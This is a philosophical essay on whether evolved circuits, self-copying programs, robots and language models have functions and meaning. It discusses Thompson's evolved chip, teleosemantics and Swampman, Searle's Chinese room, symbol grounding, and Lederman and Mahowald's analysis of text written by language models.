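1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the chip and play the circuit ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order.
3. Score the circuit by how much its output differs between the tones. Leaving out some small corrections, score = |average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its direction.
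4. Copy the best string unchanged. Make 49 more by combining and slightly altering strings from the old population, with high scorers more likely to be parents.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 5,000 generations.

The run took two to three weeks, and Thompson worked on another project in the meantime. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best of them put out a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By about generation 3,500, the best circuit did what Thompson wanted, apart from occasional spikes in the output, which disappeared about 600 generations later.

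Thompson held the cells' outputs constant to find out which cells the circuit needed to work. Only 32 of the 100 mattered. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged its performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Later tests indicated that these cells alter the timing of signals that pass nearby. The tests also showed that the circuit is inactive during a pulse of the tone, yet responds correctly to the pulse's length within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends. What stores the length in the meantime remained unknown.

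### Programs that copied themselves

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues evolved computer programs that copied themselves, unlike Thompson's circuits, which his software copied. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program the researchers had written by hand. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Copying was imperfect, so mutations appeared. Each new program replaced an existing one, so the programs competed for space.

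A program could also earn extra processing time, and therefore copy itself sooner, by computing any of nine logic functions. The simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of digits and gives 1 wherever they match and 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 available instructions performs logic, and a program must run it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to compute EQU.

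| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row produced more different programs, on average, than those in the first. They failed to evolve EQU because nothing preserved the simpler functions from which the other populations had built it. A population needed some of these simpler functions, but no particular one was necessary.

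In one population, the researchers traced every mutation that led to EQU. The program that first computed it had a parent with a harmful mutation, which had destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the parent's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the offspring, it could no longer compute EQU. An engineer might have made the harmful change on purpose, as a step towards EQU, but here it happened by chance, and the next mutation happened to produce EQU in combination with it.

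Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful steps along the way. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good reply about evolution, but it still matters for the replay view that people chose the rewards.

### The score and the structure

In both experiments, people chose the goal and selection produced a way to reach it. Thompson, for example, chose the two tones and how to score the circuits, and selection produced the circuit. Samuel's checkers program worked similarly, since he fixed its goal and the program adjusted its own weights.

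Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. He also had to correct his scoring formula, because circuits that passed the tone straight through would otherwise have earned a small score, and the population would have got stuck with them. On the selection account, passing the tone through would then have been their proper function, whatever Thompson wanted, because the function depends on the score the software actually applies.

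Thompson also did not decide what a high output would mean. Partway through the run, the best circuits put out a high voltage for the lower tone. By generation 2,800, the best circuit did the opposite. This reversal did not affect the score, which depended on how much the outputs for the two tones differed and not on which was higher. Because nobody chose the code, anyone who wants to know which tone is playing has to learn it from the circuit.

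The selection account also gives functions to parts of the circuit. If earlier circuits scored better because an unconnected cell adjusted the timing of a signal, then adjusting the timing is that cell's function, though no engineer thought of using it that way. Thompson's test shows that the circuit now depends on the cell, which is what Cummins means by a function. It does not quite establish that the cell was selected for this effect, because the cell might have ended up in that state by chance and other cells might have come to depend on it later.

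On this account, the circuit gets its functions from being copied, not from Thompson's intention. His intention explains why the software rewarded circuits that told the tones apart, but the same score would have led to the same copying if he had typed it in by accident. A critic can reply that selection by a person's chosen standard is just a slow way of designing something, so the functions are still borrowed from Thompson. It seems fairest to say that Thompson set the standard for the whole circuit, while no one decided what each part inside it would do.

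In the populations that could earn a reward only for EQU, no program ever earned it, so the programs in effect competed only at copying themselves. They tended to become shorter and to reproduce faster, though nobody had scored them for either. People were still involved, since the researchers wrote the first program and set the rules. But a program whose copying instructions break leaves no descendants, regardless of what anyone wants, so its failure is more like a heart failing to pump than a coin tester accepting a slug.

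But copying, like pumping blood, is not about anything. An answer to EQU can at least be right or wrong, but the program doesn't use the answer after giving it. Only the software that assigns rewards, which people wrote, responds to the answer.

The oscillations inside Thompson's circuit are a better candidate for content that nobody assigned. When a pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and other parts convert this into a steady high or low output. Selection shaped these parts to work together, as Millikan requires of a producer and a consumer. On her theory, one kind of oscillation might therefore mean "long pulse", although Thompson knew nothing about it when he ran the experiment. But if the circuit misclassifies a pulse, the mistake matters only to people.

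### Swampman

Suppose that one of the first 50 random strings had happened to be identical to the final one. There are more than 10^541 possible strings, so this would never happen in practice. On the selection account, that circuit would tell the tones apart perfectly but would not yet have the function of doing so. It would acquire the function once the software copied it because it scored highly, or once somebody put it to use.

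This is much harder to accept about a person than about a chip, as the philosopher Donald Davidson showed in 1987. In a passage that Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds* (1996), lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and no one can tell him from Davidson.

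Davidson held that Swampman had no thoughts and meant nothing by the sounds he made. Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, since he had never come to know them. This argument depends on what a person has learned rather than on evolution. Millikan adds that Swampman also lacks ancestors, so selection has given his organs no functions. She writes that if his brain would make good soup, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Since nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, she concludes that he does not think at all.

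Many people find this incredible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if conscious experience depends only on the present state of the body, Swampman has the same experience of red as Davidson had. Presumably it then seems to him that something red is in front of him, so his experience already seems to be about something. Defenders of the selection account must either deny that his experience would be the same or hold that a creature can be conscious without its experience being about anything.

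### Papineau's replies

Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), argues that the Swampman case is irrelevant. The claim that water is H₂O is about the liquid that actually fills rivers, so the possibility of some other clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid is no objection to it. Similarly, teleosemantics is about the states that actually play the role of beliefs and desires, and these all have histories of selection. A merely possible creature whose states played the same role without such a history would not refute the theory.

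A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, had pushed Papineau towards this answer by asking whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat if they have no beliefs or desires. Papineau first thought that it might be wrong because they are conscious. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people eat cows, which are presumably conscious too, and that killing people is worse because they have plans and relationships. Papineau came to think that moral concern depends on what mental states do, not on their history. Similarly, a traveller dying of thirst would be just as glad of another liquid that did everything water does.

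David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson raised a similar case about a brain implant. Surgeons intend to restore a patient's lost ability to form certain beliefs, but by mistake they use a duplicate implant that formed by chance overnight in the laboratory. It works perfectly, so the patient would have no reason to complain that it lacked the right history.

These cases suggest that people care about what a mental state does now. Papineau can agree, because his theory is about what beliefs are in the actual world, not why they matter. But he admits that actual Swamppeople would threaten the theory, and that it would be false if there were plenty of them. In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) tries to use this admission against the theory, with an argument similar to Davidson's that relies only on real organisms.

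The philosopher Peter Schulte objected to the analogy that history is to belief as H₂O is to water. Water's molecular structure explains why it behaves as it does, but a history of selection doesn't seem to explain how Davidson's brain works, since Swampman's brain would work in exactly the same way without that history.

In reply, Papineau (2022) takes a firmer position in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*. He compares representation to catching insects in flight. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop, although they did not inherit these features from a common ancestor that hunted in the air. They are alike because selection favoured the same abilities in each of them. Systems of representation also evolved separately in many animals and share several features, such as recognising the same thing from different cues and improving with learning. In Papineau's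 view, these systems are united by the fact that selection shaped them to fit behaviour to circumstances. He concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

This answer changes Schulte's question. Selection explains why the same features keep occurring together in different animals, even if it doesn't explain how any one brain works. But it is less clear why this should settle what Swampman lacks. Papineau allows that researchers can study representation productively without assuming that functions depend on history. He also thinks it would seem odd to deny that Swampman could represent the water around him as wet, though there may be doubts about whether Swampman could think of a particular person he had never met.

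An object's history can help explain its quirks, even for someone who doubts that history gives things their functions. Papineau gives the example of a bicycle now used as a spinning wheel, many of whose quirks would be explained by its having been a bicycle. Thompson found a quirk of this kind when he warmed his chip with a light bulb, then cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In both cases the output began to flicker for one of the tones. The circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10°C, the same range as during the evolutionary run, so no circuit had ever scored better for coping with temperatures outside it.

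### Optimised by something, or just optimised

Abram Demski's version of teleosemantics is less concerned with biology. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski holds that a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect, and distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process, such as natural selection or a person's efforts, improved it. It is structurally optimised if its features are easy to predict by assuming that it serves a purpose, wherever those features came from. For instance, a grandmaster's moves are easy to predict if you assume the player wants to win. Thompson's final circuit is optimised in both senses, but its lucky duplicate and Swampman are only structurally optimised.

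If structure is enough for meaning, Swampman has thoughts from the start, but some other accidents have meaning too. The gas in the universe passes through so many arrangements of atoms that some of it might, for an instant, form the shape "1+1=2". Demski accepts that this patch of gas would then mean that one plus one is two. Demski thinks this holds even though nobody could predict the behaviour of gas by expecting messages in it, because we have to be able to consider things individually, and for this one patch at this one moment the expectation would be right.

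If meaning requires a history, the gas means nothing, and at first neither do Swampman's thoughts. But Demski suggests that his thoughts would soon gain meaning, because his brain would give them a history by improving them as he looked around and corrected his first impressions, whereas the gas would just drift apart. Someone who thinks only evolution can supply the history can't accept this, but Dretske could accept something like it, because he thought learning could supply it too.

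A commenter on Demski's essay proposes a way to distinguish Swampman from the gas without appealing to history. Swampman has mechanisms that produce inner states and others that use those states to guide what he does, while the gas has neither. This seems a better place to draw the line, and it correctly implies that the ant's trail that looks like Churchill doesn't represent him. But it doesn't settle exactly what Swampman's states mean. Even a long history of selection leaves open whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "food", and Swampman has no such history. The commenter concedes that this problem may remain.

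Demski treats this as a choice between two useful senses of a word rather than a fact to be discovered. That is reasonable for gas, where nobody needs a definite answer, but less satisfying for Swampman, given Sundt-Ohlsen's question.

### Functions without a past

Several philosophers have tried to keep the idea that content depends on function while making function depend less on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such theories. In Nanay's theory, roughly, a part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. In Piccinini's, a function is a regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. Swampman's eyes would help him survive as much as anyone's, so on Nanay's theory they would have the function of seeing as soon as he appeared.

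Failure is hard for such theories to explain. Suppose Davidson had a cataract, so Swampman has one too. If function depended only on what the clouded lens actually does, the lens would have no function to fail at. Nanay's theory avoids this, because a clear lens *would* help Swampman. But earlobes that could detect snakes would also help people, and detecting snakes is not what earlobes are for. The theory therefore has to limit which possibilities count, which is difficult without considering what earlobes have done in the past. Piccinini can point to what is usual in a population, but Swampman belongs to no population, and the population Piccinini considers may extend into the past.

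These theories also treat the two experiments differently. Computing EQU helped a program reproduce, so it might count as a function for as long as the rewards lasted. A finished tone detector does not reproduce or maintain itself, so detecting tones cannot contribute to its fitness. On the selection account, it keeps its function because of what its ancestors did, even if Thompson never uses the chip again.

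Trained neural networks do not fit the selection account as neatly as evolved circuits do. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to one network's settings to reduce its errors, rather than choosing among competing copies. Samuel's program used both methods. Alpha kept adjusting its own weights, and whenever it won, Beta copied them. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued for a wider notion of selection that requires only that some things persist and others don't, even if nothing makes copies. He had connections between nerve cells in mind, and it is debatable whether small corrections to a network's settings would qualify.

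If they don't, a trained network might still get functions in a way that Millikan describes, by inheriting them from the mechanism that produced it. A training program is such a mechanism, but people gave it its function, so any function the network inherited would also come from people.

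## The Chinese room and the robot with sensors

Breeding and training are two ways to produce a program or a circuit. Searle's Chinese room argument applies to any machine running a program, however the program was produced. If he is right, following a program is never enough by itself for reading with understanding.

Searle's first target was a set of programs by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people would infer that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that such a machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories.

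### The man in the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English that identify the characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to send back. He doesn't know that these people call the batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the characters he sends back answers. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English stories.

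A computer that runs the program does only what the person in the room does, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either. The idea of a person carrying out a program without knowing what it does was not new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

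In 1984 Searle set out the wider argument in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shapes, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself is not enough for content.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

The Chinese room is supposed to establish the third premise of Searle's argument, that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough to give them meaning. Schweizer's *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem* defends this premise with mathematics instead. The standard axioms of arithmetic are meant to describe the ordinary whole numbers, but other structures satisfy them too. If even these precise rules fit more than one interpretation, a program for Chinese can't determine on its own what the characters stand for.

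Schweizer rejects the second premise, however, if "contents" means original intentionality. Searle is conscious of understanding English, but Schweizer thinks this only gives Searle the impression that his thoughts are inherently about things like hamburgers. So Schweizer accepts that computation cannot produce original intentionality but still thinks the mind may be computational, because he doubts that people have original intentionality either.

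Other critics attack the first premise, because a computer running a program is a physical machine and not just a set of rules. Chalmers parodies the argument by applying it to recipes: recipes are formal, form alone doesn't make something crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody could make a cake by following a recipe.

Searle has a good answer to this. A program can run on water pipes as well as on a computer, so if one of these machines has some special effect, the effect comes from the machine and not the program. Similarly, a cake is crumbly partly because of the flour, and someone who followed the recipe with sand would not get a cake. But this answer limits his conclusion, since it leaves open whether some computers understand because of their other physical features.

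### What brains are supposed to have

Searle holds that people understand English because their brains have the causal power to produce understanding. A program, he argues, only describes the form of what happens in a brain. He sees no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to make anyone wet. He also accuses believers in strong AI of a kind of dualism, because they treat the mind as independent of the brain, just as a program is independent of the machine that runs it.

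The comparison with rain assumes that understanding depends on particular materials. But a simulated adding machine gives the right sums, so some simulations do what they simulate. *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) uses the example of money. When the euro replaced the franc and the lira, money kept working, because it depends on agreements and institutions and not on what coins are made of. Searle doesn't say which properties of the brain produce understanding, so he can't show that understanding is more like rain than like money.

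Zenon Pylyshyn also challenged Searle with a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace your brain cells with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the cells did. You would go on talking as before, but Pylyshyn suggests that on Searle's view you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. This would be strange, since nothing you said or did would reveal the change. Searle could answer that the chips might have the right causal powers, but he gives no way to find out whether they do.

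### Does the whole room understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stock of characters and his scratch paper. He is like a computer's central processor, and the system as a whole understands Chinese.

Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which characters meant "hamburger". Searle adds that if taking things in, processing them and producing an output were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too.

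Several critics reply that a system inside a person can do things the person can't. Jack Copeland points out that parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if the person couldn't solve them on paper. David Cole imagines questions in Chinese such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?". The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second mind with its own beliefs and memories, which exists because Searle carries out the program. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would then not be evidence against that mind, just as he can understand English without any single nerve cell in his brain understanding it.

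Searle thinks that people believe in this second mind only because the answers are good, but whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. That objection is fair. However, he also concludes from the man's ignorance that nothing there understands Chinese, and having the man memorise the rules does not justify that conclusion.

Imagination is not much help here. Paul and Patricia Churchland describe someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains that the magnet does produce waves, but they are too slow to see. He suspects that Searle has similarly slowed understanding down until nobody recognises it.

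### A camera for the room

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. Defenders of the robot reply accept that the isolated room doesn't understand Chinese, but suggest putting the computer inside a robot that can see, walk and pick things up. This would connect its symbols to the things they stand for.

Searle first points out that those who make the robot reply concede that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. Then he imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

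Jerry Fodor objected that Searle's answer to the robot reply shows only that a man passing symbols along is the wrong kind of connection to the world, not that every kind would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle follows the rules inside it. Searle wouldn't be guilty, because he wouldn't be the one doing it. If the robot's actions are not his, his ignorance of what is in front of the camera hardly shows that the robot sees nothing. His answer to the robot reply therefore depends on his doubtful answer to the systems reply.

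However, a camera doesn't guarantee that the robot's symbols mean anything either. A small fox could set off the robot's symbol for "cat", just as a fox led Joan to think of a cat. For the symbol to mean "cat", something would have to make this an error. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which causal connections give a symbol its meaning.

### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asks how symbols could have a meaning that belongs to the system using them, rather than depending on the people who interpret them. He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more characters.

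Harnad thinks this is difficult for someone who already speaks another language. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, but they rely on their first language and their experience of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and a computer with nothing but symbols is in that position.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's criticism is narrower than Searle's. Searle's argument is meant to apply to neural networks as well as to programs that manipulate symbols, while Harnad's applies only to the latter. Harnad was also hopeful about finding a solution, and he proposed one that combines the two approaches:

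1. The system forms copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. By comparing the copies, it can judge whether two horses look different and how different they look.
2. These copies are too numerous, and shade into one another too gradually, to show which animals are horses. The system therefore also learns which features distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them, such as mules. Harnad suggests that a neural network could do this if it received feedback about the names.
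3. The system attaches the name "horse" to one category it has learned and "stripes" to another.
4. It combines names into descriptions, such as "zebra = horse + stripes". A learner who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one.

A dictionary defines words using other words, but a learner who has connected some words directly to things can use them to understand many definitions. These could even include definitions of things that don't exist, since a unicorn is roughly a horse with a horn.

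Harnad thinks meaning requires more than sensors. He argues that a stored pattern no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and that even the name "horse" means nothing until it can combine with other names to make statements. If a system could identify and describe everything its symbols referred to, he would accept that the symbols' meanings belonged to the system, though he adds that this would not guarantee subjective meaning.

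His proposal also relies on feedback from someone who already knows which animals are horses. If the teacher labels mules as horses, the network will learn to label them that way too, and its labels will be correct by the teacher's standard.

### Robots that invent words

The AI researcher Luc Steels thinks robots were already using symbols connected to the world in the early 1970s. A robot called Shakey could carry out commands such as going to the next room and approaching the big pyramid. But its designers decided what counted as "big" and as a "pyramid", so Steels accepts that its meanings came from them. Later robots learned from examples how to use words, but he thinks their meanings still came from people, who chose the examples and took the words from a human language.

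Steels and his colleagues therefore gave their robots neither words nor categories. In one of their naming games, the colour guessing game, a round goes as follows:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with several colour samples on it. One of them, chosen at random, is the speaker and the other is the hearer.
2. The speaker picks a sample and looks for a colour category that includes it and excludes all the others. If it has no such category, it creates one.
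3. The speaker says its word for the category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
4. The hearer finds the category that it associates with the word and points to the sample that fits. If the word is new or the hearer points to the wrong sample, feedback helps it to guess what the speaker meant.
5. If the hearer pointed to the right sample, both robots raise the score of the link between that word and that category, and lower the scores of competing links. If not, they lower the score of the link they used.

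Robots use high-scoring links more often, so a word that does slightly better than competing words tends to spread. They score their categories in a similar way.

The researchers measured how often the robots found a category that singled out the chosen sample, and how often the hearer pointed to that sample. In a population of 20 agents, both measures rose as the games went on, until the agents succeeded almost every time. Agents that practised without naming the colours also learned to tell them apart, but their categories varied much more from one agent to another. The categories also depended on the samples, so robots shown only shades of blue developed very fine distinctions among them.

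Steels called the problem solved because the robots had made their own categories, connected them to the world through their cameras and agreed on words for them. Nobody had programmed in the meanings or taught them with labelled examples. He took the robots' growing success as an objective test, since robots without shared words could only have pointed at random.

### Who chose the game?

The colour game left less to people than the earlier robots did, but it did not leave them nothing:

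| | Who supplied the words? | Who supplied the categories? | Who set the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey | People | People | People |
| Robots trained on examples | People | The robots, from examples that people chose | People |
| Robots in the colour game | The robots | The robots | People |

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, objects to the last column. He questions whether the robots' success is their own, since the researchers defined it and programmed the robots to achieve it. He thinks meaning requires goals, because a symbol can be used rightly or wrongly only if something counts as success or failure. He writes that "a model of lactation does not produce milk", and in his view the robots likewise only model part of what language does.

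Steels's account of meaning partly supports this objection. He writes that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, as a mushroom's colour is to someone who might eat a poisonous one. When he presented the work, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what the robots gained by using words in the same way as each other. Steels answered that otherwise their communication would fail. His answer explains why agreement helps the robots play the game, but not why playing it well should matter to them.

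A defender of Steels can reply that adults do the same for children. Parents decide which games to play with a child, which things to point at and when to praise or correct. They even supply the words, which Steels did not. Yet few people think the child's word "ball" is about balls only because of what the parents mean by it.

This is a good answer with regard to content. The researchers set the task, but anyone who wants to know what "wabado" means has to study the robots. If the researchers decided halfway through that the experiment was really about texture, the robots' words would still pick out colours. A robot that used "wabado" for a shade that all the others call "bolima" would also be wrong by a standard that no person set.

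The comparison with children is much weaker when we ask whom the content matters to. A hungry child who uses the wrong word may get the wrong food, and will still want the right food whether or not the parents approve, whereas a robot that uses the wrong word gets a lower score. Müller cites a similar objection by Ezequiel Di Paolo, that such systems have no desires and no precarious life of their own to maintain.

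In the abstract of a later talk in Rome, *Tackling the symbol grounding problem*, Steels (2012) more modestly treats some aspects of the problem as solved and others as unsolved. *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* suggests that the step from labelling things to relating symbols to one another needs the most research. In Harnad's terms, this is the step from "horse" and "stripes" to "zebra".

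### Programs and machines that learn

Searle could do the work of one of these robots by hand. He would receive numbers from a camera, compare them with stored numbers, adjust some scores and send out strings of syllables, without suspecting that the numbers had to do with colours. So if his argument works against Schank's programs, it also works against programs that learn.

The colour game also suggests a better argument for Searle's conclusion, because it doesn't depend on what a man in a room would know. Suppose somebody runs the same program with microphones instead of cameras, and by coincidence a series of musical notes produces the same numbers as the colours did. The program would go through the same steps and settle on the same words. But if "wabado" is about a shade of blue when the program runs with cameras, it is about a range of pitches when it runs with microphones. The program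 therefore doesn't determine what the word is about, so Searle is right about programs as such.

This doesn't show that the robots' words are about nothing. The two cases differ in what the sensors respond to and in what the robots have learned to name, and these are facts about physical machines. None of Searle's three premises rules out that such facts could give a machine's states content. Dretske, for example, could say that as a robot learned, one of its states acquired the function of indicating a shade of blue. Searle would still require the machine to have the right causal powers, but he leaves open which materials could have them.

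Müller separates an easy problem of grounding from a hard one. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce the role of meaning in behaviour. The hard problem is to explain how physical things give rise to meaning at all, and it includes the experience of understanding. Steels's robots are relevant to the easy problem because they use words to decide where to point and correct themselves when they fail, much as the walker does with the map. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they consciously understand anything.

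In *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, Moisl notes that philosophers disagree about Searle's argument. Moisl proposes building models on the assumption that a system has original intentionality only if intentionality plays a causal part in how the system works. Moisl argues that intentionality plays no such part in an ordinary computer, because the symbols affect the machine only as physical tokens.

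The colour game is at least a partial exception. "Wabado" gained its high score because it led hearers to samples of a certain shade, so its connection with that shade helps to explain why the robots still use it. Searle could reply that this is only a history of causes and effects. But Schank's programs had no such history, and a system that learns only from text would have one at best indirectly, through the people who wrote the text.

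## Text written by language models

Steels's robots could see the colours they named, but a language model trained only on text cannot see what it writes about. It learns from what people have written, yet it produces sentences that nobody has written before. The meaning of these sentences might come from those people or from the model, or the sentences might have no meaning until a reader gives them one.

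The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know without contributing ideas of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view "bibliotechnism" and ask how well it can explain what models write. By their definition, only someone with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words with "basic" meaning. Other marks can have "derivative" meaning, a form of derived intentionality that depends on words with basic meaning. A library, unlike a librarian, has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so if models are libraries, any meaning in their text must be derivative.

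That would support the replay view about meanings, but the meanings would come from the people who wrote the training text, most of whom had no machine in mind, and not from the chatbot's makers. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) points out that engineers design a chatbot without deciding the content of its answers.

Even if a model's words refer to something, the model itself may not. When a photocopier prints "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet, but the photocopier doesn't.

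### From a photocopier to a new sentence

Suppose a biographer writes that Shakespeare was born in 1564. The same words in the thousandth printed copy are also about Shakespeare, because a chain of causes connects them to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise this chain. If a loose page blows into a photocopier that starts by accident, the copy is still about Shakespeare.

The simplest language models choose each word according to how often it follows the words just before it in the training text:

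P(next word | previous *n* − 1 words)

If *n* is 1,000, the model in effect copies long passages, so its output is meaningful for the same reason a photocopy is. If *n* is 1, the model ignores the context and draws each word at random, as if from a bag containing every word of the training text. Each word is a copy of one that somebody wrote, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, but the words together are nearly always gibberish. If they happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald deny that the result is a meaningful sentence, because the words are in that order only by chance, like the lines in the trail of Putnam's ant.

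They then imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful. The words and the structure both come from what people wrote, though in different ways.

| Machine | Its single words | Its sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Photocopier, or model with *n* = 1,000 | Meaningful | Meaningful |
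| Model with *n* = 1 | Meaningful | Meaningless, even if they look right |
| Model with *n* = 2 or 3 | Meaningful | Borderline, and longer ones probably meaningless |
| Program that swaps names | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Modern language model | Meaningful | Meaningful |

A sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald therefore require a model to be sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. As a rough test, a model trained on intelligible text should reliably produce intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish should produce gibberish. Modern models clearly pass the first part of this test and very probably the second.

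On this account, a language model can write entirely new sentences whose meaning is still only derived. Lederman and Mahowald do not analyse "intelligible", and their judgement about the lucky sentence rests on intuition. But most people have the same intuition about the ant, and the account explains it without supposing that the model has a mind.

### "Marion Starlight"

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a difficulty for the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, became increasingly paranoid, took part in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction.

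The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from an earlier use. In a second task, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names the picture's parts and uses those names to describe it. Since the picture is new, nobody can have referred to its parts before. Lederman and Mahowald had not tested this thoroughly, but they expected models to succeed.

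On the library view, the new names must still depend on some human's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways the names might depend on them, and object to each.

People rate a chatbot's answers during training, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Perhaps names the chatbot invents refer to things because of the raters' intentions. But models without this training also seem to write meaningful text, and could probably invent names just as well.

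The text might instead get its meaning from the intentions of the model's creators. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the reading still refers to that temperature, because the makers intended every reading to stand for one. Lederman and Mahowald reply that one team might build a model to calculate the probabilities of sentences while another builds the same model as a chatbot, and that it would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. This seems less odd after the example of the coin tester moved to Panama, since the same state in the same mechanism can mean different things when the mechanism has different jobs. A better objection is that the thermometer's makers also supplied a scale, which determines the temperature each reading stands for, but nobody supplied a rule connecting "Marion Starlight" with Robespierre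 rather than Danton.

The third candidate is the user, who may intend the invented name to refer to whomever the text best describes. Lederman and Mahowald object that if a random generator happened to produce the same prompt, with no user involved, they think the name would still refer to Robespierre. But by their own account, words that come together by chance are not a meaningful sentence, so nobody would have asked for a new name. Intuitions about such a case may not count for much against the ordinary one, in which a person did ask.

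Finally, readers might supply the reference. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that a machine's text can mean what readers would take it to mean. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but object that readers could just as well interpret letters the wind blew into the sand. A defender of the library view would have to distinguish the model from the wind without attributing intentions to the model. Lederman and Mahowald's own account offers a way to do this, because a model, unlike the wind, is sensitive to whether its training text makes sense.

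Their objections also assume that every new name must get its meaning from the same source. Ellis's slab could become a map either because somebody made a stencil of it or because a walker steered by it, and new names might also get their meaning in different ways.

Another explanation, Lederman and Mahowald suggest, is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Attributing this intention to the model would help predict how it answers further questions about Starlight, which an interpretationist like Dennett would count as evidence that the model has the intention. Anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should therefore become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald add that this wouldn't make models especially clever, since rabbits and spiders have beliefs too. The argument gives no such reason to someone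 like Searle, who rejects interpretationism altogether.

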